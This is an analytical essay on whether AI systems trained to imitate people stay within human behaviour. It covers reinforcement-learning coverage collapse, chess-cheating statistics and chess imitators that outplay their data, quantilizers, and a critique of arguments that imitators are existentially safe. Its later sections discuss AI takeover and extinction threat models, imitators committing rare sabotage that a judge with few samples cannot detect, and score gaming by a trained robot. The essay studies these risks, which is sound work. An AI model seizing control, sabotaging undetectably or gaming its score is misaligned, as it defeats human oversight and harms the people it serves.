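Ideal reweighting cannot explain the lost questions. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found one mechanism for the loss in how training moves toward its goal. They studied REINFORCE, the basic algorithm on which the most widely used methods build. It raises the scores of responses that earn more than the current average reward, but it changes each score in proportion to how often the model already gives that response.

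An invented example shows the effect. A model gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.8, 70% of the time. It gives a bad answer, with a reward of 0, 20% of the time and the best answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.66. For a small step size, the score of each answer changes in proportion to its probability times its reward minus 0.66:

- decent answer: 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.098
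- best answer: 0.10 × 0.34 = 0.034
- bad answer: 0.20 × (−0.66) = −0.132

The best answer's score goes up, but the decent answer's score goes up almost three times as much. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the best answer becomes slightly less likely. The average reward still rises because the bad answer also becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues call the extreme version coverage collapse. They constructed a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to give a best response. Training with REINFORCE then makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, and the recovery takes exponentially many steps. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward and stopped early would have a model that had almost lost its best behavior. Sampling error doesn't cause the collapse, because it happens even with perfect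 information about the rewards. Huang and colleagues expect collapse in real training too, but their theorem shows only that it can happen, not how often it does.

A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the reward to approach its maximum, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become very rare. This is compatible with an experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which adding a small KL penalty left the model's accuracy on one attempt about the same but made it solve far fewer problems when given 128 attempts at each.

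Huang and colleagues proved that repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference to the latest model mitigates the problem, because each stage can then use a strong penalty and still make progress. But resets let the model drift further from people. They also don't fully solve the problem in practice, since ProRL used them and still lost more questions than it gained.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

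Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it excludes little. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. On the AIME, a trained model solved almost no problems that its original model did not.

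Lucky guesses might explain this result, because an untrained model's answers vary more and so give it more chances to hit the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the untrained model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. Luck is a less likely explanation for the coding results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

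Later experiments gave similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Imitating a stronger model has a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tried. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 41% on the first attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36%. Within 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the starting model 63%, and the model trained with reinforcement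 learning 55%. Imitation can take a model beyond its old effective support if the demonstrator was already beyond it, so the source of the demonstrations matters to whether an imitator is human-bounded.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models new abilities. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to carry out sequences of operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Models that practiced whole sequences of 5 to 10 operations improved on sequences of up to 30, while models that practiced only single operations gained little on sequences. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples did well at the practiced lengths but deteriorated sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Combining known skills over a longer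 task is a new ability in the ordinary sense. But He and colleagues didn't measure whether the untrained model would have succeeded in thousands of attempts, so training may have raised a very small probability of success to a large one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known weakness of the standard method, which has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at or just beyond each model's limit. In each of three rounds, they had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, fine-tuned the student model on the solutions, and then applied reinforcement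 learning.

Across five models, the average share of test problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models together began with 538 unsolved problems, and 226 of those became solvable. Since 350 were unsolved at the end, 38 problems that were solved at the start must have become unsolved.

This shows that training can move the effective support at a budget of 256 attempts, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because the teacher's solutions, though few, came from outside the model. A problem unsolved in 256 attempts may also have a success rate of up to 1.2%, and Wu and colleagues would probably have found a solution with their larger budgets. Some of the starting scores also look low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts, while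 Zhang and colleagues got 68% from Qwen3-8B-Base on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Differences in prompts, length limits or answer formats could explain the gap, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers properly.

Much of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A behavior whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in two was always in the exact support, but no realistic test would have found it before training. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a film quotation showed that rewards for partial success can produce such a rise. For ordinary training that rewards only the final answer, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues, because training cannot reward successes that never occur. That evidence doesn't establish a ceiling for other methods or for much longer training, and none of these studies tested a model above 32 billion parameters.

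### What these studies leave open about human behavior

All of these experiments count correct answers, which a program can easily check thousands of times. Nobody has run equivalent experiments on honesty or sabotage. Checking errors would also matter at this scale. If a checker wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a model that never misbehaves has a 56% chance of being flagged at least once in 8,192 attempts.

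A narrower range of behavior has a different value for conduct than for problem-solving, because losing a rare correct solution is always bad, while losing a rare act is good if the act is sabotage.

The closest evidence here about habits is Zhang and colleagues' count of how responses opened. Rewarding a model for correct mathematics made it start nearly every response the same way. That habit helped, since forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement in accuracy. A less innocent habit might spread for the same reason, but the experiment did not test one.

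The starting models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, itself a product of reinforcement learning. The 98% overlap in solved questions is with that starting model. Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments started from pre-trained models, which are closer to imitators of human text. But a pre-trained model given 1,024 attempts may still solve problems that few people could, or fail at problems that most people find easy.

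## Can steps that are each human-like add up to something no human would do?

They can, because small departures from human frequencies multiply. So far we have mostly used the probability ratio to compare single behaviors, such as one report or one decision at a traffic light. An AI agent that runs a project takes hundreds of actions. It can stay fairly close to human frequencies at each one and still do something over the whole project that no human would do in practice.

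### A hundred choices from the best 1%

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a developer wants better results than people usually get. One method is to collect whole human attempts and pick at random from the best 1% of them. No attempt then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Another method is to filter at each step, picking from the best 1% of the actions that people take in that situation. Each action becomes up to 100 times as likely, so the probability of the whole path can rise by a factor of up to

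100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰.

The probability that a human follows a path with that ratio is at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. If eight billion people each attempted 100 such tasks a day for a century, they would make about 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts, and almost certainly none would follow that path. The path is still in the literal support, because people take each of its steps with nonzero probability, but it is far outside any effective support.

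The factor can be much smaller. If the same 1% of people make the best choice at every step, the whole path has a human probability of 1% and a ratio of only 100. The maximum applies when people who choose well at one step are no more likely than others to choose well at the next. Most real tasks are somewhere in between, since skilled people tend to make many good choices but nobody makes all of them.

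The same problem affects the quantilizer, a proposed system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. Its main attraction is a guarantee that it will cause, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as the trusted distribution would, even if nobody foresaw the harm. But the guarantee covers only a single choice. If the system picks a whole plan from the best 1%, the factor is 100, but if it picks each of 100 actions that way, the factors multiply to 100^100, a limit too high to be useful.

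Picking whole plans also limits a system if it keeps to plans that people are likely to produce. A good human plan is enough for stacking blocks, but curing cancer probably requires a plan that people almost never produce.

Picking step by step does work for the few tasks whose steps are separate, meaning that the harm from each action depends only on that action and no action changes the situations that follow. The total expected harm is then at most 100 times the human total, however many steps there are.

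### How chess officials recognize an engine's moves

Chess officials face this problem because some players secretly copy moves from an engine, a program that plays better than any human. Most engine moves are ones a human might play, so a single move proves little, but a long run of them is much stronger evidence of cheating.

The International Chess Federation's *Fair Play Regulations* (FIDE, 2024) approve only one statistical method for detecting such cheating, designed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. In *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025), an article for arbiters, Regan compares finding the engine's preferred move to getting heads in a coin flip. A player rated about 2100, a strong club player, matches the engine on about 50 moves in 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected rate rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, about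 world-champion level.

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a player exceeds the expected result. FIDE presumes cheating above a z-score of 4.25 online or 5.00 in person, and the player must then rebut the presumption. An honest player would reach 4.25 about once in 100,000 times and 5.00 about once in 3.5 million. A score of 2.50 is enough to support other evidence of cheating.

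On the coin-flip scale, one can work out how many moves it would take a cheat rated 2100 to reach these thresholds on average.

| Share of moves that match the engine | Moves to reach 4.25 | Moves to reach 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 25 |
| 75% | 73 | 100 |
| 60% | 452 | 625 |
| 53.3% | 4,065 | 5,625 |

A cheat who always copies the engine is only twice as likely as an honest player of the same rating to play each matching move. After 25 moves, the cheat is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely to have played the whole sequence. The player in the last row copies two moves in a 30-move game and otherwise plays honestly. That player would need nearly 190 games to reach the in-person threshold, although two good moves at the right moments could decide many of those games.

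The real method has two stages. The first is a quick screening that puts every player on the coin-flip scale, where 50 is the expected score. A score of 70 occurs naturally once in 30,000 results, but FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so a few honest players should reach it. Regan once found a 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only four points in nine games. Arbiters can therefore use screening to decide whom to watch, but not to establish guilt.

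The full test estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each possible move in each position. One version of the model, in Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, is

pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power e^((δᵢ/s)^c).

Here p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's top move, pᵢ is the probability of another move, and δᵢ is how much worse the engine rates that other move. The sensitivity, s, measures how well a player notices small differences (lower is better), and the consistency, c, measures how well the player avoids large mistakes. The test compares the player's actual moves with these probabilities on how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often the player chose a move the engine rated equally good, and how much the player's moves lost on average.

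How often a player is expected to match the engine depends on the positions as well as the player's rating. Hans Niemann's 2022 win over the world champion Magnus Carlsen set off a cheating scandal. The Spectrum, the student newspaper of the University at Buffalo, reported that Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of moves, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. But the positions in that game had unusually obvious best moves, so the model projected 69%, and Regan judged the result normal.

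Regan's method tests whether a whole sequence of moves is typical of a reference population, defined by the players' skill and the situations they faced. But it measures only how closely the moves resemble an engine's. It would not detect a player who played in a way no human ever has, unless the moves were also unusually good.

### AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move

Sometimes a single move does look inhuman. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Many commentators took move 37 of the second game as a sign that the program had gone beyond human play. Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote after the match that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. It did not explain the calculation.

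AlphaGo assigned the same one-in-10,000 probability to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. So a human also played a move that unlikely, within days of AlphaGo's.

Moves that are individually improbable can be fairly common as a group. Most Go positions offer hundreds of legal moves. If 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a human will play one of the 200 about 2% of the time, or about twice in the 100 moves one player might make in a game. Most such moves are blunders, and moves 37 and 78 stood out because they were good as well as rare.

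If AlphaGo always chooses move 37 in that position, the probability ratio is 10,000. The move still passes the support test, as does every other legal move in the game.

### Playing better than anyone in the training data

Allowing only common behavior might not avoid these problems. Chess experiments have shown that an imitator can do better than people even if it always does what most people do in each situation, and so never plays a one-in-10,000 move.

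Developers usually use a setting called temperature to control how strongly an imitator favors common behavior. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near 0 makes the system choose the most likely behavior almost every time.

In an invented example, human players find the best move in any position 40% of the time and make each of six possible mistakes 10% of the time. An imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 73% of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0, because the best move is more common than any particular mistake. Lowering the temperature never makes a move more than 2.5 times as likely. But if each choice is independent, a human plays 40 best moves in a row about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ games, while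 the imitator at a temperature near 0 does it in almost every game.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models to continue the written record of a game, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models' input did not include the board, the players' ratings or the rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels.

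At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated below 1000 and the model trained on players rated below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. At higher temperatures that advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1, assuming that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The imitator's average score then equals the average of the demonstrators' scores, which cannot exceed the highest one. A low temperature works as a majority vote. If the demonstrators make different mistakes, their votes for wrong moves are split, and the imitator picks the best move.

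Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions. In games played by the 1000-rated model, Stockfish estimated that lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, with gains of over five percentage points in some positions. This pattern makes sense for weak players, who often play reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game.

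A majority vote can also make play worse. If 45% of players fall for the same trap and 40% find the best move, the imitator falls for the trap every time. The vote removes errors that vary between people but reinforces errors that many people share.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the third model failed because its data were less varied. They counted moves in positions that had come up more than 100 times and found less variety in the data with the higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. With only three models, the results also fit a simpler explanation, that a fairly small model that isn't shown the board may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever its data.

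They cautioned that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. But removing errors throughout a long task may be enough to produce a performance no human could match.

### Predicting human moves without playing human games

The Maia project at the University of Toronto set out to make a program play chess like a human, mistakes included. It began with nine models, each trained on 12 million Lichess games by players in one narrow rating band. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind it, measured how often each model predicted the move a human had played. The Maia models matched human moves 46–52% of the time, while versions of Stockfish that the group weakened by limiting how many moves ahead they searched matched only 35–40%. So weakening an engine does not make it play like a human, even if it loses as often as one. When a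 human made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

But every version of Maia also plays above the rating band it learned from, as Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare playing the 1100 version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players," whose individual mistakes average out. Even the 1900 version plays above its band, which counts against the idea that 1500-rated players are already too alike for a vote to help. In the group's example of a tempting but wrong pawn move, the models predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500, so a committee of weaker players would presumably still vote for it.

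The committee also does better on the usual score for such models, the rate of correct predictions. In the invented example with a 40% best move and six mistakes at 10% each, a model that exactly reproduces human frequencies predicts the human's move 22% of the time, while a model that always names the best move is right 40% of the time. A developer who looks only at this score would choose the second model, although it never makes a mistake and the players make one on most moves.

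Later models predict single moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves correctly, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best model, on the same test positions. In its tests, giving the model the seven preceding positions helped considerably. Earlier Maia models used only the current board, but people follow plans, so their moves also depend on what they did before. As with the drivers at ten amber lights, an imitator that ignores the past may combine moves that no one player would.

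Skill has also become a setting. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, a single network that takes a player's rating category as an input. Researchers can change the category while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed, so the network that imitates a beginner is the same one that imitates an expert. In Maia-3 the setting is continuous. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula for a rating k:

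e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The two fixed ingredients are lists of numbers that the model learned during training, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. The strongest humans are rated about 3000, but nothing in the formula prevents a setting of 4000. That setting would extrapolate beyond the human games in the training data, so it might not produce play of that strength.

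### Combining what different people know

An imitator can outperform every demonstrator even at a temperature of 1, if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and an entomologist each answer questions perfectly in their own field and wrongly in the other's, but write only about their own. An imitator that matches their recorded answers exactly, with a k of 1, answers both kinds of question perfectly. Each answer is typical of the people who answer such questions, but neither the lawyer nor the entomologist could have given all of them.

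*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the chess experiment, calls this skill selection. It proves that, with two experts, skill selection requires each expert to contribute more, on average, where they are better than the other. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the experts are no longer equally likely to supply every example.

They also reproduced the majority vote, which they call skill denoising, by having simulated experts write about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing was right more than 80% of the time at temperature 0, but only about 20% of the time at temperature 1. The experts' mistakes were independent by design, which is rarely true of people.

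Their third route, skill generalization, combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows who somebody's mother is and another knows where that woman was born, a model might say where that person's mother was born when neither expert could. A human who had read both experts could do the same, so whether the answer is within human limits depends on whether the reference population includes such readers.

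In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) distinguishes two ways a system could be better than the best human. It can have a lower average error than any one person, or it can beat the best person on each question. Removing noise and combining different people's specialties easily achieves the first. The second requires more, such as inferring answers that lie between what different people know, or finding a pattern that people have missed. An imitator could therefore do no better than the best person on any question and still be better overall than anyone who has ever lived.

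### What a limit promises per step, per trajectory and per lifetime

A developer who caps the probability ratio must choose the unit, and each choice gives a different promise.

A cap on each step keeps the imitator from taking actions that people in the same situation would almost never take. This helps against harms that need only one action, such as deleting a database, but does little against a harmful plan made of ordinary actions. The cap also becomes hard to apply once the imitator reaches a situation no human has been in, because there is no human frequency to compare with.

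A cap on whole trajectories limits every single act within them as well as harmful plans, such as a fraud that takes 100 steps. But to guarantee a trajectory cap of 20 through equal caps at each of 100 steps, a developer can let no action become more than about 1.03 times as likely, which amounts to discarding only the worst 3% of actions at each step. A limit on total KL divergence also restricts change over the whole trajectory, but only on average.

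A trajectory cap also limits ability. In the invented chess example, it would allow 40 best moves in a row at most 20 times as often as humans play them, or about once in 4 × 10¹⁴ games, so the majority vote would be almost useless. A developer can't get a large improvement on a long task under a tight cap like this unless some people already perform that well reasonably often.

A cap on lifetimes would cover patterns that take years to appear, such as a clerk who steals a little from each employer. It would also rule out any system, including a language model, with the combined knowledge of a lawyer, an entomologist and every other specialist, because no human life contains all that expertise. One human lifetime is also a poor comparison for a system that runs as a million copies. If one person in a million ever commits some crime, a cap of 20 times the human probability allows each copy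 a 20-in-a-million chance of committing it, so the expected number of copies that do is at most 20. But because the cap doesn't require the copies to act independently, it would also permit a 20-in-a-million chance that all of them commit the crime together, which a million separate people would practically never do.

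## Which reading do the arguments for the safety of imitators need?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument fails on the support reading of "human-bounded," because some people would do almost anything. Much of it holds on the typicality reading, but only if developers have not filtered the demonstrations very hard.

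### Two premises about people

Cohen and Hutter consider a disaster in which an imitator gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenseless, and then causes or allows extinction. They start from the premises that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that, if someone did, very few humans would accept extinction. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to distinguish from one. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, it probably won't do this. Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper rebutting six longer arguments, most of which involve a hidden subroutine that takes over the imitator for its own ends.

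The premise about accepting extinction is a claim about frequency, since "very few" does not mean "none." Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would let humanity die out. An imitator that always acted like that person would satisfy the support reading but not the typicality reading. An imitator that matched human frequencies would accept extinction in one case in 1,000, and one with a ratio cap of 20 would do so in at most one case in 50.

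The premise about total control is also a claim about frequency, here a frequency of zero. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none of them has ruled the world. As with a model that never misbehaves in 8,192 tests, that record only puts an upper limit on the probability of the event. If every life were an independent trial under the same conditions, the limit would be about three in 100 billion, with 95% confidence. For a million copies of a faithful imitator, each running for the equivalent of a lifetime, the expected number of takeovers would then be at most 0.00003. But this assumes that the copies seize power no more often than people do. If they did so 10,000 times as often, the limit would be 0.3.

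The phrase "any human" sounds like the support reading, because it suggests comparing the imitator with each person in turn and finding no match. That reading would be enough to rule out total control if humans had exactly zero probability of taking it, which we cannot establish from history. But Cohen and Hutter also describe the training target as "indistinguishability from humans," which is much stricter. If a judge can draw unlimited samples, an imitator is indistinguishable from people only if its frequencies match theirs.

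A judge who sees only a few samples may be unable to tell an imitator from a human, even if the imitator does some rare things far too often. In the earlier example, the imitator commits sabotage on one occasion in 1,000, while people do so on one in a million. If a judge sees a single occasion, equally likely to come from the imitator or a person, the judge can identify the source correctly at most 50.05% of the time. A judge who sees 1,000 occasions from the same source can do much better, because the imitator has a 63% chance of committing sabotage at least once, compared with 0.1% for people. A world takeover would immediately reveal that the source was not a normal human, but by then nobody could use the evidence.

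### Unable or unwilling to take control?

Restraint may not be the reason nobody has ruled the world. When Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has gained total control because nobody has been able to, so history contains no data on what people would do if they suddenly could. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they probably won't be powerful enough to take over, and he didn't think weakness was a sound guarantee in the long run.

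The objection is easier to assess if one splits the probability into factors:

P(takes control) = P(able to) × P(does so, if able).

If no human is able to take over the world, the historical record would look the same whether everyone wanted to or nobody did. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would then be unable to take over either. But imitators can become more capable than their demonstrators, as the chess models did at low temperatures, and we can't infer from the record what such a system would choose to do.

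Grilo replied that people also lack the desire. Someone who received $10 million would rather invest it safely than take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and so would a good imitator. Grilo also expected power to grow gradually and to be spread among many imitators, which would keep any one of them in check. Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks, but thought many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and would be surprised if the share were below 10%. Both were guessing, but the fraction of people who would misuse power is the right quantity to estimate. On the support reading, that fraction is irrelevant because one willing person is enough.

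Barnett's objection is weaker against the premise about extinction. Barnett was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, although another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed to groups that might. But this confidence comes from extrapolating to a situation that no human has been in. Suppose, borrowing Barnett's figure for the $10 trillion, that 10% of people would seize control if they could, and that one in 1,000 of those would then accept extinction. A faithful imitator with the ability to take over would end humanity in one case in 10,000. With a ratio cap of 20 on the whole sequence, the rate could be as high as one in 500.

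### What survives a filter for achievement?

Developers cannot use a filter to add a takeover to the data, because no demonstration contains one, but they can use it to raise the share of demonstrators who would accept extinction. If that share is one in 1,000, keeping only the top 1% of people by wealth or influence could raise it to one in 10, and keeping only the top 0.1% could raise it to 100%. These are upper limits, and the real change would depend on how closely wealth or influence is related to indifference about other people's lives.

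Filtering also changes whom the imitator is trained to resemble. It could be indistinguishable from the high achievers in its training data and still easy to tell apart from people in general. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which they consider a much greater extinction risk and which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible." A developer who filters for achievement also gives up some human likeness for competence, so their reassurance about imitators applies less clearly to the filtered imitator.

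Their strongest reply comes from their discussion of an argument by David Krueger. Krueger suggested that "accomplish X optimally" may be a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would," so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue X by any means, including taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answered that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. If only some demonstrations looked optimal, the imitator would have to learn the awkward rule of acting like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few.

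They then considered a dataset in which every action is optimal, the extreme case of filtering for achievement. They doubted that anyone could build one, because people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. They also pointed out that no human has ever behaved optimally, if optimal behavior includes taking over the world to be sure of success. People agonize for hours over the wording of a paper and make ever smaller chips, but even such thorough efforts look nothing like a takeover.

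This reply is a good answer to the fear that one round of filtering will turn an imitator into a ruthless optimizer, since the best 1% of human plans are still human plans. It is less convincing for repeated filtering, because after the first round developers usually filter the model's own attempts, so the training data may include things no human has done. The reply also doesn't cover lesser harms. The company that filtered its contractors' reports ended up with fabricated data because fabrication improved the reports' scores, which can happen even if the company can't recognize optimal work.

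### What staying within the support guarantees

The support guarantee is the weakest formal guarantee, since it rules out only events that have exactly zero probability under human behavior. But stronger guarantees also require the system to stay within the support. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers a designer who writes down part of what matters as a score and leaves the rest unstated. The designer assumes only that the demonstrators handle the unstated part reasonably well, so that the hidden cost of their behavior is, on average, below some fixed limit. This assumption doesn't limit the cost of actions that no demonstrator ever takes. If hidden costs can be arbitrarily large and the system has any chance of taking such an action, its worst-case expected cost is unbounded.

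A steering angle can take any value in a range, and under a smooth distribution each exact value has a probability of zero. A system that always uses the angle it calculates to be best therefore has no guarantee of this kind, even if its calculation gives some weight to imitating people. To get a guarantee, it would have to choose at random from a distribution close enough to the human one.

Very small human probabilities matter as well as zeros. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that people tolerate bad events that happen one time in ten but keep most devastating ones below 1%, so the rarer an event is under human control, the worse it might be. They would worry much more about an event that went from one in a billion to 1%, a ten-million-fold increase, than about one that went from 1% to 2%. The support reading permits both increases.

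### The quantilizer's limit on expected cost

The quantilizer is an ideal version of the top-q filter. Its inventor, Jessica Taylor, proved the 1/q limit on its average harm, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports. The proof is short. A quantilizer makes no behavior more than 1/q times as likely, so M(b) ≤ H(b)/q. Let c(b) be the hidden cost of behavior b, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(b) and adding up over all behaviors gives

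Σ M(b)c(b) ≤ (1/q) × Σ H(b)c(b).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the human's expected cost. Taylor also proved that no other system with the same limit on cost can achieve a higher expected score.

The assumption that costs are never negative means that human behavior has no hidden benefits. Carey relaxes it by allowing hidden benefits up to some ceiling g. The limit on expected hidden cost then rises from C/q to

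C/q + g(1 − q)/q.

With C = 1, g = 5 and q = 0.01, the limit rises from 100 to 595. The extra term is needed because a filter can remove beneficial acts that were offsetting some of the harm.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, even a slight change in frequencies can be disastrous. Suppose people choose actions A and B equally often, A has a hidden benefit of X, and B has a hidden harm of X, so the two cancel on average. A system that chooses B 51% of the time does an expected net harm of 0.02X, and X can be arbitrarily large. Carey proved that when hidden benefits are unlimited, exact imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. The strategy with the best guarantee therefore depends on what the designer can rule out.

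| Hidden costs and benefits | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a ceiling, costs do not | Quantilizing, with a suitable q |
| Costs have a ceiling, benefits do not | Exact imitation or the single best-scoring action |
| Neither has a ceiling | Exact imitation |

With q = 1, a quantilizer is a faithful imitator. As q approaches zero, it picks the best-scoring action in the support, and the limit on its expected harm grows without bound. That limit can become too loose to be useful long before q reaches zero. With q = 0.001 and a badly designed score, a quantilizer in the amber light example could act like the reckless imitator and run every red light.

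Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, the aim was to keep a hopping robot upright and moving forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning taught the robot to lean forward and fall over. In all three games, reinforcement learning scored high but did badly at the real aim. Quantilizers, which imitated the human attempts that scored best, did better at it.

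Quantilizers were less impressive compared with plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than the imitator in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. Only one of those two, a pinball game, met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. The theorem only limits how bad a quantilizer can be, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that the guarantee is a poor guide to when filtering will help.

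### Is extra ability always paid for in safety?

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the same extent that it becomes more powerful. One natural way to build a quantilizer is to ask a language model how a good person would do a task, draw 1/q answers, and keep the best. With a single draw, the system is about as safe as a random good person, and no more capable. It is unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because a good person is unlikely to do either. More draws make improbable answers more likely to appear, including harmful ones. The best answer might come from imitating a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or from imitating a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

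The probability ratio makes the trade-off precise. Suppose people achieve some feat once in a million attempts. For a system to achieve it nearly every time, the cap on its ratio must be about a million. But under that cap, any harmful act that people commit once in a million attempts could also happen nearly every time. The developer can therefore guarantee less, though the actual harm may be much smaller than the cap allows if the harmful act doesn't improve the score.

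Jermyn also considered the method too expensive to be competitive. The amount of selection in bits is log₂(1/q), so a hundred draws provide only 6.6 bits and a million provide about 20. Jermyn thought developers would probably get more for their money by training a larger model for longer.

Prompts can weaken a guarantee too, without any extra draws. Asking for the work of an "extremely capable" person makes rare ability more likely, but Jermyn notes that it also raises the odds of bad outcomes, such as a useful technology that also makes pandemics easier to engineer. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests that a prompted language model can be modeled as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. If people write a given prompt once in a billion texts, a guarantee relative to human writing in general becomes a billion times weaker. A developer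 could instead compare the output only with human texts that begin with that prompt, but would then have to trust a very small and possibly strange group of texts.

One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from human behavior, not to make generative models safer. They are useful when the trusted distribution is safe and a mild filter is enough for the task. The reader expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the danger that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. That seems right if developers need only a small improvement. A filter that keeps the top half can at most double the rate of any harm, so most of the risk depends on how people behaved before filtering.

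Another reader proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of fairly good research would gradually improve. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he was not reassured, because a series of small improvements could still lead from the median human to a dangerous system. Ratios multiply from one round of filtering to the next, which supports this worry.

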